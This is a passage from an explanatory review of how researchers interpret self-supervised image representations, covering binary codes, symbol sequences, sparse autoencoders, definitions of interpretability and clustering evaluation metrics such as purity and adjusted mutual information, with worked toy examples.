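The evidence that people can interpret the bits is weaker. The lay summary describes them as switches that can react to a property such as the presence of a person or an animal. In the paper's main example, bit 0 separates photos of tench (a fish) and French horns that include people from those that don't. The paper illustrates only four of the 256 bits and doesn't measure how many of the others have a recognisable meaning. The average entropy of a bit is about 0.9, so a typical bit splits a collection roughly one third to two thirds, and a handful of examples can't establish what groups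 that large have in common. The version with new heads uses its codes only temporarily, to train a better embedding, and every bit loses its meaning each time the head is replaced.

### Symbols and tokens

Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz (2025), in *Extracting Symbolic Sequences from Visual Representations via Self-Supervised Learning*, tried to describe each image with a sequence of up to eight symbols. One network turns the embedding from a frozen DINO model into symbols from a vocabulary of 128, 256 or 512. A second network turns the symbols back into a vector, which has to match the output of the DINO model. Training also uses the first one, two and four symbols alone, to encourage the first network to put general information before details.

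Choosing a symbol is an abrupt step, which makes it hard to work out how small changes to the parameters would affect the result. Three ways around this have been tried: a very sharp but still smooth choice, a smooth choice with added random noise, and rounding to the nearest entry in a table of learned vectors.

The sequences lost a lot of information. On CIFAR-10, a probe reached 92.6% accuracy with DINO's embeddings but only 53.0% with the best sequences. Limited capacity can't be the reason, since a single symbol from a vocabulary of 128 is enough to distinguish ten categories. Training evidently made poor use of the symbols.

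Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz present attention maps as evidence that the symbols are readable. These maps highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a symbol. Symbol 279 often corresponds to a bird's body. The patterns were less consistent for ships, and shared symbols often marked the background. The sharp choice without noise produced the clearest maps, but its probe accuracy never exceeded 33.4%, so the most readable symbols in this experiment were far from the most informative.

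STELLAR keeps more information by using continuous vectors, but only a few of them. Zhao, Kiblawi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization*. It represents a photo by 16 vectors, called tokens, and a table of where each token applies:

Z = LS

S contains the 16 tokens, and each row of L gives the shares of those tokens in one patch, which add up to 1. A patch on the edge of the dog in photo 4 might be 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "sand", and its row of Z is then 0.7 times the "dog" token plus 0.3 times the "sand" token. For 196 patches and vectors of 768 numbers, S and L together have 15,424 numbers, about a tenth of the 150,528 in a full set of patch embeddings. "Sparse" here means that there are few tokens, not that most of their numbers are zero.

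STELLAR separates S from L because matching altered copies of a photo requires a representation that stays the same when the program shifts or crops the photo, whereas reconstructing the photo requires one that changes. It matches the tokens in S across copies and reconstructs the image from LS. When Zhao and colleagues shifted photos by 5 to 30 pixels, S hardly changed and L changed steadily. STELLAR connects tokens across photos by assigning them to shared prototypes, and it balances the assignments with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, as DINOv2 does for its teacher. Without the step that matches tokens across copies, training collapsed, and a probe's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 2.7%.

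| Representation (networks of the same size) | Probe accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Reconstruction error (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, one embedding per image | 76.5 | Not possible |
| DINO, 196 patch embeddings | 70.3 | 3.27 |
| MAE, 196 patch embeddings | 66.3 | 3.02 |
| STELLAR, 16 tokens | 73.3 | 3.06 |

FID compares the statistics of reconstructed and real images, and lower is better. STELLAR's tokens match MAE on reconstruction and clearly beat it on accuracy, but they are three points less accurate than DINO's single embedding. Zhao and colleagues' headline figure of 79.1% comes from a much larger network. STELLAR also started from a trained MAE model in these tests, and training from scratch lowered its accuracy to 65.3%.

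The paper shows where selected tokens apply in a photo and which other photos contain the most similar tokens. This lets a person check both where a token applies and what it means, which a bit for the whole image doesn't allow. But the published examples are again selected, and the paper doesn't test whether people would agree on them.

### Extracting features from a finished network

A sparse autoencoder takes the second route and leaves the original network unchanged. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few sparse features. Fel and colleagues' library of 32,000 patterns in DINOv2 is one example. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the standard equations:

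z = σ(Wᵀ(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The first equation turns the embedding x into a list z of activations, one for each feature. W and b are learned, and in the basic version σ replaces negative values with zero. The second equation rebuilds the embedding. Each column of D is a feature's direction, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus b. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

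where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(z) penalises activity, for example by adding up the activations. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

The TopK rule makes the second term unnecessary by keeping the K largest activations for each embedding and setting the others to zero. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit across a whole batch, so the embedding of a crowded street can use more features than that of an empty sky. Some features may never activate, much like the empty clusters in DeepCluster. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) adds a term to the loss to prevent this.

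### How a feature defines a group

All the inputs that activate a feature form a group. If the autoencoder works on whole-image embeddings, the members are photos, and if it works on patch embeddings, they are patches. In an example with the ten photos, each embedding has two numbers. There are three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and W is the same as D. The autoencoder only numbers its features, but a person who looked at the photos might name these "beach", "street" and "dog". With b = 0 and K = 2, the activations are:

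| Photos | Embedding | Beach | Street | Dog | Rebuilt embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (beaches) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 4 (dog on a beach) | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | (1.5, 1) |
| 5, 6, 7 (streets) | (−2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (−2, 0) |
| 8 (dog on a pavement) | (−1.5, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | (−1.5, 1) |
| 9, 10 (other dogs) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (0, 2) |

The groups are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {4, 8, 9, 10}. Photos 4 and 8 each belong to two of them, so photos can be grouped by both place and subject. The activations also show how strongly each photo fits a group. For example, photo 4 is a weaker example of a beach than photo 1.

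With K = 1, photo 4 would keep only its beach activation. Its rebuilt embedding would be (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 1. Each photo would then belong to one group, and the groups would partition the photos by place.

The example fits three features into two numbers by giving beach and street opposite directions. This works as long as the two rarely occur together. A photo of a seafront road with equal amounts of both would have the embedding (0, 0) and activate neither feature.

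Researchers partly choose where a group ends. Klotz and colleagues count every input with an activation above zero as a member, however weak. The TopK rule also fixes the average group size. In their main experiments K was 32, so the average group contains up to 25% of the photos with 128 features and less than 1% with 4,096. Individual groups can be larger or smaller, unlike those of SeLa.

Partitions, binary codes and sparse features therefore preserve different things:

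| | Can an item belong to several groups? | Is degree kept? | Can the embedding be rebuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | No | No | Only as the average of the item's cluster |
| Binary code | Yes, one for each bit that is on | No | Not without training a separate decoder, and then only roughly |
| Sparse features | Yes, up to K with the TopK rule | Yes | Approximately, as a weighted sum of directions |

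In the example, k-means with three clusters puts photo 4 among the beaches. The average of that cluster is (1.88, 0.25), which keeps only a quarter of the photo's dog value. Sparse features avoid this loss, but a person checking a photo with 32 active features has to look at 32 groups, instead of the one group that a partition assigns it.

### When features and concepts do not line up

In a real autoencoder, the features often divide the images differently from the concepts that people have in mind. Researchers distinguish three patterns.

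**Splitting** replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it in terms of groups, with the broad group approximately equal to the union of smaller groups that barely overlap. For example, a larger autoencoder might replace the dog feature with one for dogs outdoors, {4, 8}, and one for dogs indoors, {9, 10}. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives an exact model in which the narrower features all keep the direction of the original. Each embedding keeps the same reconstruction and number of active features, so the loss is the same for both versions. A person can understand both small groups, but no feature represents dogs in general.

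Klotz and colleagues give a different visual example, in which one feature responds to stripes, another responds to bellies, and the two together represent a striped belly. Strictly, this is the intersection of the two groups, but their matching procedure combines features by union, which would also include striped wings and plain bellies. Larger dictionaries can split a concept across more features, and moderate sizes did best in their tests with labelled attributes and edited photos.

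**Absorption** causes a general group to lose some of the photos that belong in it. Suppose that photo 10, the close-up of a dog's face, has an activation of 1 for "dog" and 1 for "face close-up", and that the two directions are at right angles. The autoencoder can replace both with a single feature that points halfway between them and has an activation of √2, or 1.41. The rebuilt embedding is identical, but the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active features falls from two to one, so the change lowers the sparsity penalty. The general dog feature is now inactive for photo 10, and its group shrinks to {4, 8, 9}.

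This is difficult to notice by looking at examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the images which most strongly activate the general feature can still be correct examples. A person who looks through them sees only dogs and has no reason to suspect that face close-ups are missing.

Researchers have mostly measured absorption in language models, using the first letters of words. In the procedure *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, a probe finds the direction for a letter, a second step selects the features that best detect the letter, and the absorption rate measures how often these features miss it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates of up to about 0.35, which rise with the number of features and with sparsity. Rates for images may differ. The procedure also judges features against a human concept, so if a model handles dogs' faces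 separately from other dogs, a dog feature that misses faces could describe the model correctly.

**Composition** merges concepts that often occur together. If sand and surf each have an activation of 1 in most beach photos, one combined feature saves as much as in the dog's face example. But for a desert photo with sand and no surf, the combined feature alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.5, so merging helps only if the two seldom appear apart. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists composite features among the limitations of sparse autoencoders, alongside splitting and absorption. Barlow, however, would have taken the frequent pairing of sand and surf as a clue that both belong to a larger thing. Whether the combined feature is an error depends on whether someone wants to find sand or beaches.

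Benou and Riklin Raviv learn parts and wholes separately, so they don't have to choose between them. They train one autoencoder on CLIP's patch embeddings and another on its whole-image embeddings, then learn a table of links that predicts the activations of the image features from those of the patch features. The links can't be negative and most are zero, so each image feature depends on only a few patch features. For example, a bird feature depends on features for heads and wings.

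To test the links, they used labels to pick the best feature for each of 11 categories and for each category's parts. The learned table recovered 89% of the correct links between parts and categories. A table based on the positive part of PMI, the measure behind the 2015 affinities, recovered only 30%, and one based on simple co-occurrence recovered 63%. About nine in ten links were correct in both the learned table and the PMI table, so PMI's weakness was missing correct links.

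## What "interpretable" means for a representation

Researchers describe slots, bits, clusters and sparse features as interpretable, but they use the word in different senses. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas and that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that the literature still often treats interpretability as a single property. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. This definition doesn't specify what a model has to present or how to test whether anyone understood it. Researchers use at least seven senses of the word for visual representations.

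### Seven senses

**Decodable.** A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the representations of new images. This depends on which probes count. *Excess Separability* (2026) sums up the debate by noting that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, make the same point with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an image x with embedding f(x) and label y(x),

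I(f(x), y(x)) ≤ I(x, y(x))

An embedding can't contain more information about the label than the pixels do. Without a limit on the probe, raw pixels would therefore count as the most interpretable representation.

A unit is **explicit** if the system outputs it directly, as a list of members or a mask, without a probe trained on labels. K-means clusters are explicit, but the objects Li and colleagues found in DINOv2 are not, because finding them took a trained probe. The term describes only the format of the output, so all 9,330 ways of dividing the ten photos into three groups are explicit, even those that make no sense.

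Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with concepts that people understand, and use human labels as a stand-in for human judgement. They compare a group with a label by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the group's members that have the label and R is the share of all items with that label that are in the group. The dog group {4, 8, 9, 10} scores 1 because it contains every photo labelled "dog" and no others. Without photo 10, a close-up, P is still 1, but R falls to 0.75 and the score to 0.86.

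A group is **learnable** if people can recognize new members after seeing examples, without having to name the group. Laina and colleagues designed a test for this in 2020. A person sees ten random members of a group, then two new images, one from the group and one from outside it, and picks the one that belongs. Coherence is the rate at which people pick correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

**Describable.** The same test measures describability if a short description replaces the ten examples. The score then depends on the description as well as the group, since a poor description can make a clear group look obscure.

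**Locatable.** Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed people examples of a sparse feature and asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. A heatmap estimates where the feature really is active. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the average. A click above the average scores

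0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m)

If 80% of pixels are below average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 95% of all pixels, the score is 0.88. A click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the image.

An explanation is **faithful** if it matches what the model computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a second model can reproduce nearly all of a first model's predictions while using completely different features. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Where these are correlated with race, a rule based on race could predict the model's output fairly accurately, but it would be unfaithful because the model doesn't use race.

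A feature that can be decoded from a representation is not necessarily faithful to how the network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that its later layers never use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that complex probes are more likely to find such unused features.

### Hard cases

The senses come apart in cases that are easy to imagine, some of which researchers have found in real models.

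| | Explicit? | Matches an ImageNet category? | Learnable? | Describable? | Locatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster of blurry photos | Yes | No | Less easily | Yes | No |
| A cluster of beach volleyball photos | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cluster that people recognise but can't name | Yes | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A concept that only a strong probe can read | No | No group to compare | No group to show | No group to describe | No group to locate |

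Laina and colleagues found that clusters with very mixed ImageNet labels often consisted of blurry or grainy images. "Low quality photo" describes blurry photos of a fish, a street and a sofa well, even though they share no object category. People sometimes did better with such a description than with ten examples, presumably because they first looked for a common subject in the examples. The blur covers the whole picture, so it makes little sense to ask where it is.

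ImageNet has one category for volleyball, but a network trained with SeLa split it into clusters that included indoor and beach games, a difference people can easily see. Suppose a collection has 1,300 volleyball photos, 500 of them from beaches, and a cluster contains exactly those 500. Its purity is perfect because every photo is labeled "volleyball", but its F1 is only 0.56 because it leaves out the other 800. Neither score measures how well the cluster matches beach volleyball, which it does perfectly.

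A longer list of labels can solve this problem. Laina and colleagues (2022) trained a "reverse probe", which predicts an image's cluster from its labels. Two clusters fitted the ImageNet label "French horn", and the probe told them apart much better once the labels also recorded whether a person was present. The match score therefore depends on the list of labels as well as the model.

People may be able to recognize a visual group that has no name. An example is hard to give in print, because a successful description would supply the name. In the tests, people might pick new members correctly 95% of the time after seeing examples but only 70% with the best available description. That could mean that no short phrase captures the group, or just that nobody has found one. Colin and colleagues also allow for features that people can locate but can't put into words.

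A model can have a clear group for red squares without having a direction for red. Laina and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. In a version with numbers, red squares have the embedding (−1, 1), blue squares (1, 1), red circles (1, −1) and blue circles (−1, −1). The second number gives the shape. Colour depends on the product of the two numbers, which is −1 for red and 1 for blue, so detecting it requires a stronger probe than a linear one. In the original example, a linear probe for colour did no better than chance. K-means with four clusters still finds "red square", "blue square" and the other two combinations, each of which a person could recognise at once.

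These groups get the full score on the reverse probe. With four clusters of equal size, an image's cluster carries 2 bits of information. Labels for both shape and colour predict the cluster completely, so they capture both bits, while labels for shape alone capture 1 bit.

The stronger the probe, the harder it is to tell whether the structure lies in the embedding or in the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models, addresses this by training the same kind of probe on both real and arbitrary labels. A probe is selective if it does well on the real labels and badly on the arbitrary ones. If a probe for colour were 90% accurate on both, its accuracy would mostly show what the probe can memorise.

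### The argument for groups

The case for learning groups instead of relying on embeddings has four premises:

1. People should be able to examine the units of a representation one at a time.
2. A system can display the members of a group.
3. People can judge whether those members belong together.
4. What people judge is what the model encodes.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation, but warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. Visual groups could mislead in the same way, since a model may use the "dog" group differently for photos that also belong to the "beach" group, and checking each group separately would not reveal this.

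The best reply is that people can find errors without understanding the whole system. Anyone who sees a street in a group of beach photos can spot the mistake without looking at any other group. A single coordinate of a feature vector often can't be checked this way, because its value depends on an arbitrary rotation of the feature space.

Being able to display a group's member images is not in itself an advantage over embeddings, because people can use images to inspect embeddings too. Lipton describes the usual method, which is to take one image and list the others whose embeddings are closest to it. A probe can also sort a collection of images by any property for which labels exist.

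Unlike a list of nearest neighbours, a group has a boundary. Every photo has nearest neighbours, however isolated it is, but it may not be on their lists. In the two-number embeddings used earlier to illustrate sparse features, the two nearest neighbours of photo 4, the dog on the beach, are beach photos, but photo 4 is not among the two nearest neighbours of either. The lists therefore leave open whether photo 4 is a beach photo, whereas a group has to include or exclude it, and a person can disagree with that choice. This makes a group easier to dispute than a neighbour list, but not always a better description of the embedding, because the boundary may be arbitrary, as it was for the turning dog's head.

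People also have to check large groups by sampling. If a tenth of a group's members don't belong, ten members picked at random will all belong about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Showing only the strongest examples of a feature makes such errors even harder to notice.

People are good at finding themes in a group of items, even where there may be none, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether the items belong together. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest locatability score of six models.

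Objective tests are better, but people can also pass them for the wrong reasons. Earlier researchers had shown people images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely did, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, the rate for guessing, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. This is harder to do in a test that shows only members, such as the one for coherence. Experimenters can also make it harder by taking the outsider from the most similar group. So the premise is reasonable if "judge" means sorting new images correctly, but weak if it means having an opinion about a set of pictures.

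The premise about what the model encodes is the most doubtful, as the pale strip in the beach photos illustrated. Klotz and colleagues make the same point about labels, noting that a feature can match an attribute because both occur with a certain background. The format of a group does not prevent this.

One reply is that experimenters can change an image and see whether its group changes, as Isola and colleagues did when they removed colour from a patch. Another is to build a system whose later steps receive only the group, such as a program that chooses which photos to show a user solely from their cluster numbers. Such a system is close to what Rudin recommends, a model that people can follow by design, although the network that assigns photos to clusters is still opaque. If the program still uses the full embedding, the clusters are only a summary made afterwards. Lipton calls such summaries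 post-hoc explanations and warns that they can be plausible but misleading.

### An automatic score for image features

Tests with people are slow, so researchers often use automatic metrics instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such metrics mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated them. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual metrics for sparse autoencoders meet that standard. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store concepts as nearly perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and that these directions make sense to people. A sparse autoencoder can find many nearly perpendicular directions, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they make sense to people.

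Their own metric is the autointerpretability score, which other researchers had developed for language models. There, one model reads passages of text marked with a feature's activations and writes an explanation, and a model then uses the explanation to predict the activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Images have no words to mark, so Chiaburu and colleagues added captions:

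1. They train a sparse autoencoder on patch embeddings.
2. They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and a captioning model describes the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares.
3. For a given feature, a language model receives the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate it, and writes one sentence about what they have in common.
4. The language model then receives that sentence and the captions for ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones, and predicts the activation in all 160 squares.
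5. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

The explanation for one feature, that it responds to green vegetation such as leaves and grass, scored 0.76. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares as a control, the average score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do contain the relevant information. Of the seven senses, the score combines describability and locatability, with a language model replacing the person.

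### The user study

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the score reflects human judgement by giving 21 people the same two tasks, with pictures instead of captions and three levels of activation. They excluded five people for vague or missing explanations, leaving 16. The study covered two features. On the feature for bare branches, the language model scored 0.66 and the participants averaged 0.51. On the feature for water, the model scored 0.88 and the participants averaged 0.63.

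Across 14 test images, the model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This evidence is encouraging but limited. It shows that people and the language model tended to score lower on the same images, whereas researchers use the score to compare features. Both features were also easy to name. A study that included confusing features could show whether a low score means that people are confused or only that the captions left out what mattered. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that any step in the process, including the captioning, could cause a low score.

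### Metrics that disagree

In their main experiment, Chiaburu and colleagues tested DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from captions, as CLIP did) and a standard vision transformer. They applied each model to three image collections: bird photos, 100 categories from ImageNet, and Caltech 101, which also covers everyday categories. For each of the nine pairs of model and collection, they trained three types of autoencoder, each with 12,288 features. The third type, matching pursuit, adds one feature at a time, choosing each to account for what the earlier ones left unexplained.

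They then calculated seven metrics for the 27 autoencoders. One, the monosemanticity score, measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The table gives the averages for each type of autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Share of features active | Quality of reconstruction (R²) | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
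| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three types rebuild the embeddings well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that people can understand the features. The two metrics meant to measure understanding give conflicting results, with matching pursuit scoring highest on autointerpretability and lowest on monosemanticity.

Of the 21 pairs of metrics, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction. None of the three involved the monosemanticity or autointerpretability score, and two had the opposite sign from what was expected. For instance, the most similar feature directions were closer together in sparser autoencoders, which were expected to have more distinct directions.

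Part of the disagreement probably comes from how Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the monosemanticity score. They add up the similarities of image pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature, and divide by the number of all pairs in the collection. A feature that is fully active on only ten nearly identical photos out of 1,000 scores at most 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. A vague feature that is fully active on 900 photos with an average similarity of only 0.1 scores 0.08. The formula tends to give higher scores to features that are active often, and the score did fall in all nine combinations as the autoencoders became sparser. The results are good evidence against using this version of the score to compare autoencoders of different sparsity, but weaker evidence that similarity among images has nothing to do with interpretability.

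The correlations also compare averages for whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether two metrics would agree about which features of a single autoencoder are clearest.

### Is interpretability one quantity?

The disagreement could mean that human understanding has several independent parts, or that some of the metrics measure it badly. Colin and colleagues' results somewhat favour the second explanation. They compared six models by how well people located features, how well people's descriptions fitted the images, and how much different people's descriptions agreed. The three measures correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.84. These figures are uncertain because they come from only six models, and a single feature can still be easy to locate and hard to name. But the results suggest that tests with human participants may agree with one another better than automatic metrics do.

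A more basic problem is that the automatic metrics may not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random parameters. When Klotz and colleagues tested metrics for this, only the two they had built from human labels did so reliably. A metric that can't make this distinction can't support a claim that training has produced interpretable features.

Whether sparse features are more interpretable than the embedding itself can even depend on the metric. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the two for DINOv2 on the bird photos. Sparse features had a higher autointerpretability score than the raw coordinates (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060). *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which proposes a new way of training sparse autoencoders, uses the monosemanticity score as its primary measure of interpretability. An improvement on that score may well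 be real, but the score measures how similar a feature's images are, and people would still have to test whether they can learn, name or locate the feature.

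## Comparing groups with labelled categories

Many image collections come with human labels, so researchers can test a model's groups without recruiting anyone. They compare the groups, formed without labels, with the categories people gave the same images. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* treats such labels as a substitute for user judgements, which are expensive to collect. Researchers use several scores, which can rank the same groups differently.

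### Two kinds of purity

Majority purity is the share of a cluster's members that have the cluster's most common label. For a whole partition, it is the average across clusters, weighted by cluster size. The 59% that Isola and colleagues reported for their clusters of places was a majority purity.

Suppose someone labels photos 1 to 4 "beach", photos 5 to 8 "street", and photos 9 and 10 "neither". The partition by main subject is {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 8, 9, 10}. The most common label is "beach" in the first cluster, with three photos, "street" in the second, with three, and "neither" in the third, with two. The partition's majority purity is therefore (3 + 3 + 2)/10, or 0.8.

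This score ignores how the remaining labels are distributed. Entropy purity takes the whole distribution into account:

Π = 1 − H/log K, where H = −Σ p log p

p is the share of the cluster that has a given label, and K is the number of labels on the list. The entropy H is zero if all members share one label and log K if all K labels are equally common.

Majority purity and entropy purity can give very different numbers. With 1,000 labels, as in ImageNet, a cluster split evenly between two labels has a majority purity of 0.5 but an entropy purity of 1 − log 2/log 1,000, or 0.90. An entropy purity of 0.5 means that H is half of log 1,000, as in a cluster split evenly among about 32 labels (the square root of 1,000). The majority purity of that cluster is only about 0.03. Laina and colleagues (2020) used entropy purity, and found that people could still recognise most clusters of intermediate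 purity, from 0.5 to 0.8, which are as mixed as clusters split evenly among 32 labels (at 0.5) to 4 labels (at 0.8).

Entropy purity also depends on the number of labels in the list. The dog group {4, 8, 9, 10} has one photo labelled "beach", one labelled "street" and two labelled "neither", so its entropy is 1.5 bits. With a list of three labels, its purity is 0.05. If the list had 1,000 labels, the same photos with the same labels would have a purity of 0.85.

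### Why small clusters look pure

Splitting a cluster never lowers the majority purity of a partition, because the original cluster's most common label still covers the same number of items across the two parts, and another label may be more common in one of them. The average entropy purity can't fall either. Strehl (2002), in *External (model-free, semi-supervised) Quality*, points out that both measures reach their maximum when every item has its own cluster.

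The effect is large well before that point. Pairing ImageNet photos at random gives every pair a majority purity of at least 0.5 and an entropy purity of at least 0.90. Ten photos with ten different labels still have an entropy purity of 0.67. The effect is smaller in larger clusters. SeLa's 3,000 clusters hold about 430 ImageNet photos each, and a cluster of that size would have an entropy purity of only 0.12 if every photo had a different label.

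Mutual information allows for a correction. It measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label:

I = Σ P(u, v) log [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))]

The sum runs over all pairs of a cluster u and a label v. The ratio in the brackets is again r, which here measures how much more often a cluster and a label occur together than chance predicts. Mutual information is therefore an average of the PMI, computed for clusters and labels instead of neighbouring patches.

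For the partition by subject, I is 0.922 bits, out of the 1.522 bits needed to specify the labels completely. But splitting clusters raises mutual information just as it raises purity, and ten clusters of one photo each give all 1.522 bits. A common remedy is to use normalised mutual information, which is I divided by the average of the cluster entropy and the label entropy. It lies between 0 and 1, and it lowers the score of very fine partitions because the cluster entropy grows with the number of clusters.

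This remedy is incomplete. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, assigned items to clusters at random, 10,000 times for each number of clusters, and compared the results with a fixed "true" partition. The average normalised score rose with the number of clusters, most visibly when there were few items per cluster. They therefore subtract the score expected by chance:

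adjusted score = (I − expected I) / (maximum I − expected I)

The expected value is the average over all random partitions with the same cluster sizes and the same label counts. For the partition by subject it is 0.415 bits, so almost half of the 0.922 bits would be expected by chance. If the maximum is the average of the two entropies, 1.546 bits, the adjusted score is (0.922 − 0.415)/(1.546 − 0.415), or 0.45.

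| Groups, compared with the place labels | Majority purity | Normalised mutual information | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| By place | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By main subject | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Ten groups of one photo | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| One group of ten photos | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the adjustment, ten groups of one photo each score higher than a sensible grouping by subject. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) identify the normalisation as one source of bias, because it divides by an amount that depends on the algorithm's output. In their tests on networks, this bias affected which algorithm ranked best.

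### Predicting the cluster from the labels

All these scores compare clusters with one list of labels in which each image has a single label. The reverse probe that Laina and colleagues developed in 2022 can use many kinds of label at once, because it predicts the cluster from the labels. The method has five steps:

1. A finished network computes embeddings for ImageNet photos, and a program rescales every coordinate to the same average and spread.
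2. K-means divides the embeddings into 1,000 clusters.
3. Each photo receives a long list of yes/no attributes. ImageNet supplies its category, and models trained on other labelled collections add objects, 365 kinds of place, materials, textures, colours and photographic style.
4. A linear predictor learns to name the cluster from the attributes, with a fifth of the photos held back.
5. The predictor's average loss on those held-back photos gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

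The bound follows from

I(cluster, labels) = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels) ≥ H(cluster) − average loss

H(cluster) is the uncertainty about a photo's cluster before anyone looks at its labels. For 1,000 clusters of equal size, it is 9.97 bits. H(cluster | labels) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate it directly for so many attributes, but no predictor can have an average loss below this remaining uncertainty. If the loss is 3 bits, the labels supply at least 6.97 bits of information about the cluster. Apart from sampling error, a poor predictor can only make clusters look less interpretable than they are.

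The predictor receives all the attributes at once, so it can learn that "red" and "square" together indicate one cluster. An ordinary linear probe for colour found nothing in the earlier example with red squares. Researchers could train a separate probe for each combination of attributes, but most combinations have too few examples.

The score depends on choices made in the first two steps. As the example of bright and dark beaches showed, stretching a coordinate can change what k-means finds, so the score describes the embeddings under only one scaling. Mutual information also rises with the number of clusters, so Laina and colleagues compared all the models at the same number. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same with more than 1,000 clusters.

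### How earlier models ranked

Laina and colleagues tested models released up to 2021, so their ranking does not cover DINOv2 or DINOv3 and is now mainly of historical interest. The table shows a selection of their results. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and MoCo is a family of methods that match altered copies of photos, as SimCLR does.

| Network | Training | Accuracy of an ordinary probe (%) | Reverse probe: normalised mutual information (%) |
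|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, 200 passes through the data | 67.7 | 64.8 |
| ResNet-50 | PCL-v2, matching copies plus clustering | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-50 | SeLa-v2, clustering | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV, clustering | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | – | 83.2 |
| Vision transformer | MoCo-v3 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
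| Vision transformer | DINO | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Vision transformer | Supervised | – | 94.4 |

Methods that used clustering during training generally scored higher on the reverse probe than others with similar probe accuracy. The clearest example is PCL-v2, which scored four points higher than MoCo-v2 with almost the same accuracy. SwAV is an exception, since it did no better than DINO. Laina and colleagues argue against the concern that a test based on clusters favours methods that train with them. They note that these methods form their clusters differently from the test, and that MoCo-v3, which uses no clustering, was one of the two highest-ranked self-supervised ResNet-50 models.

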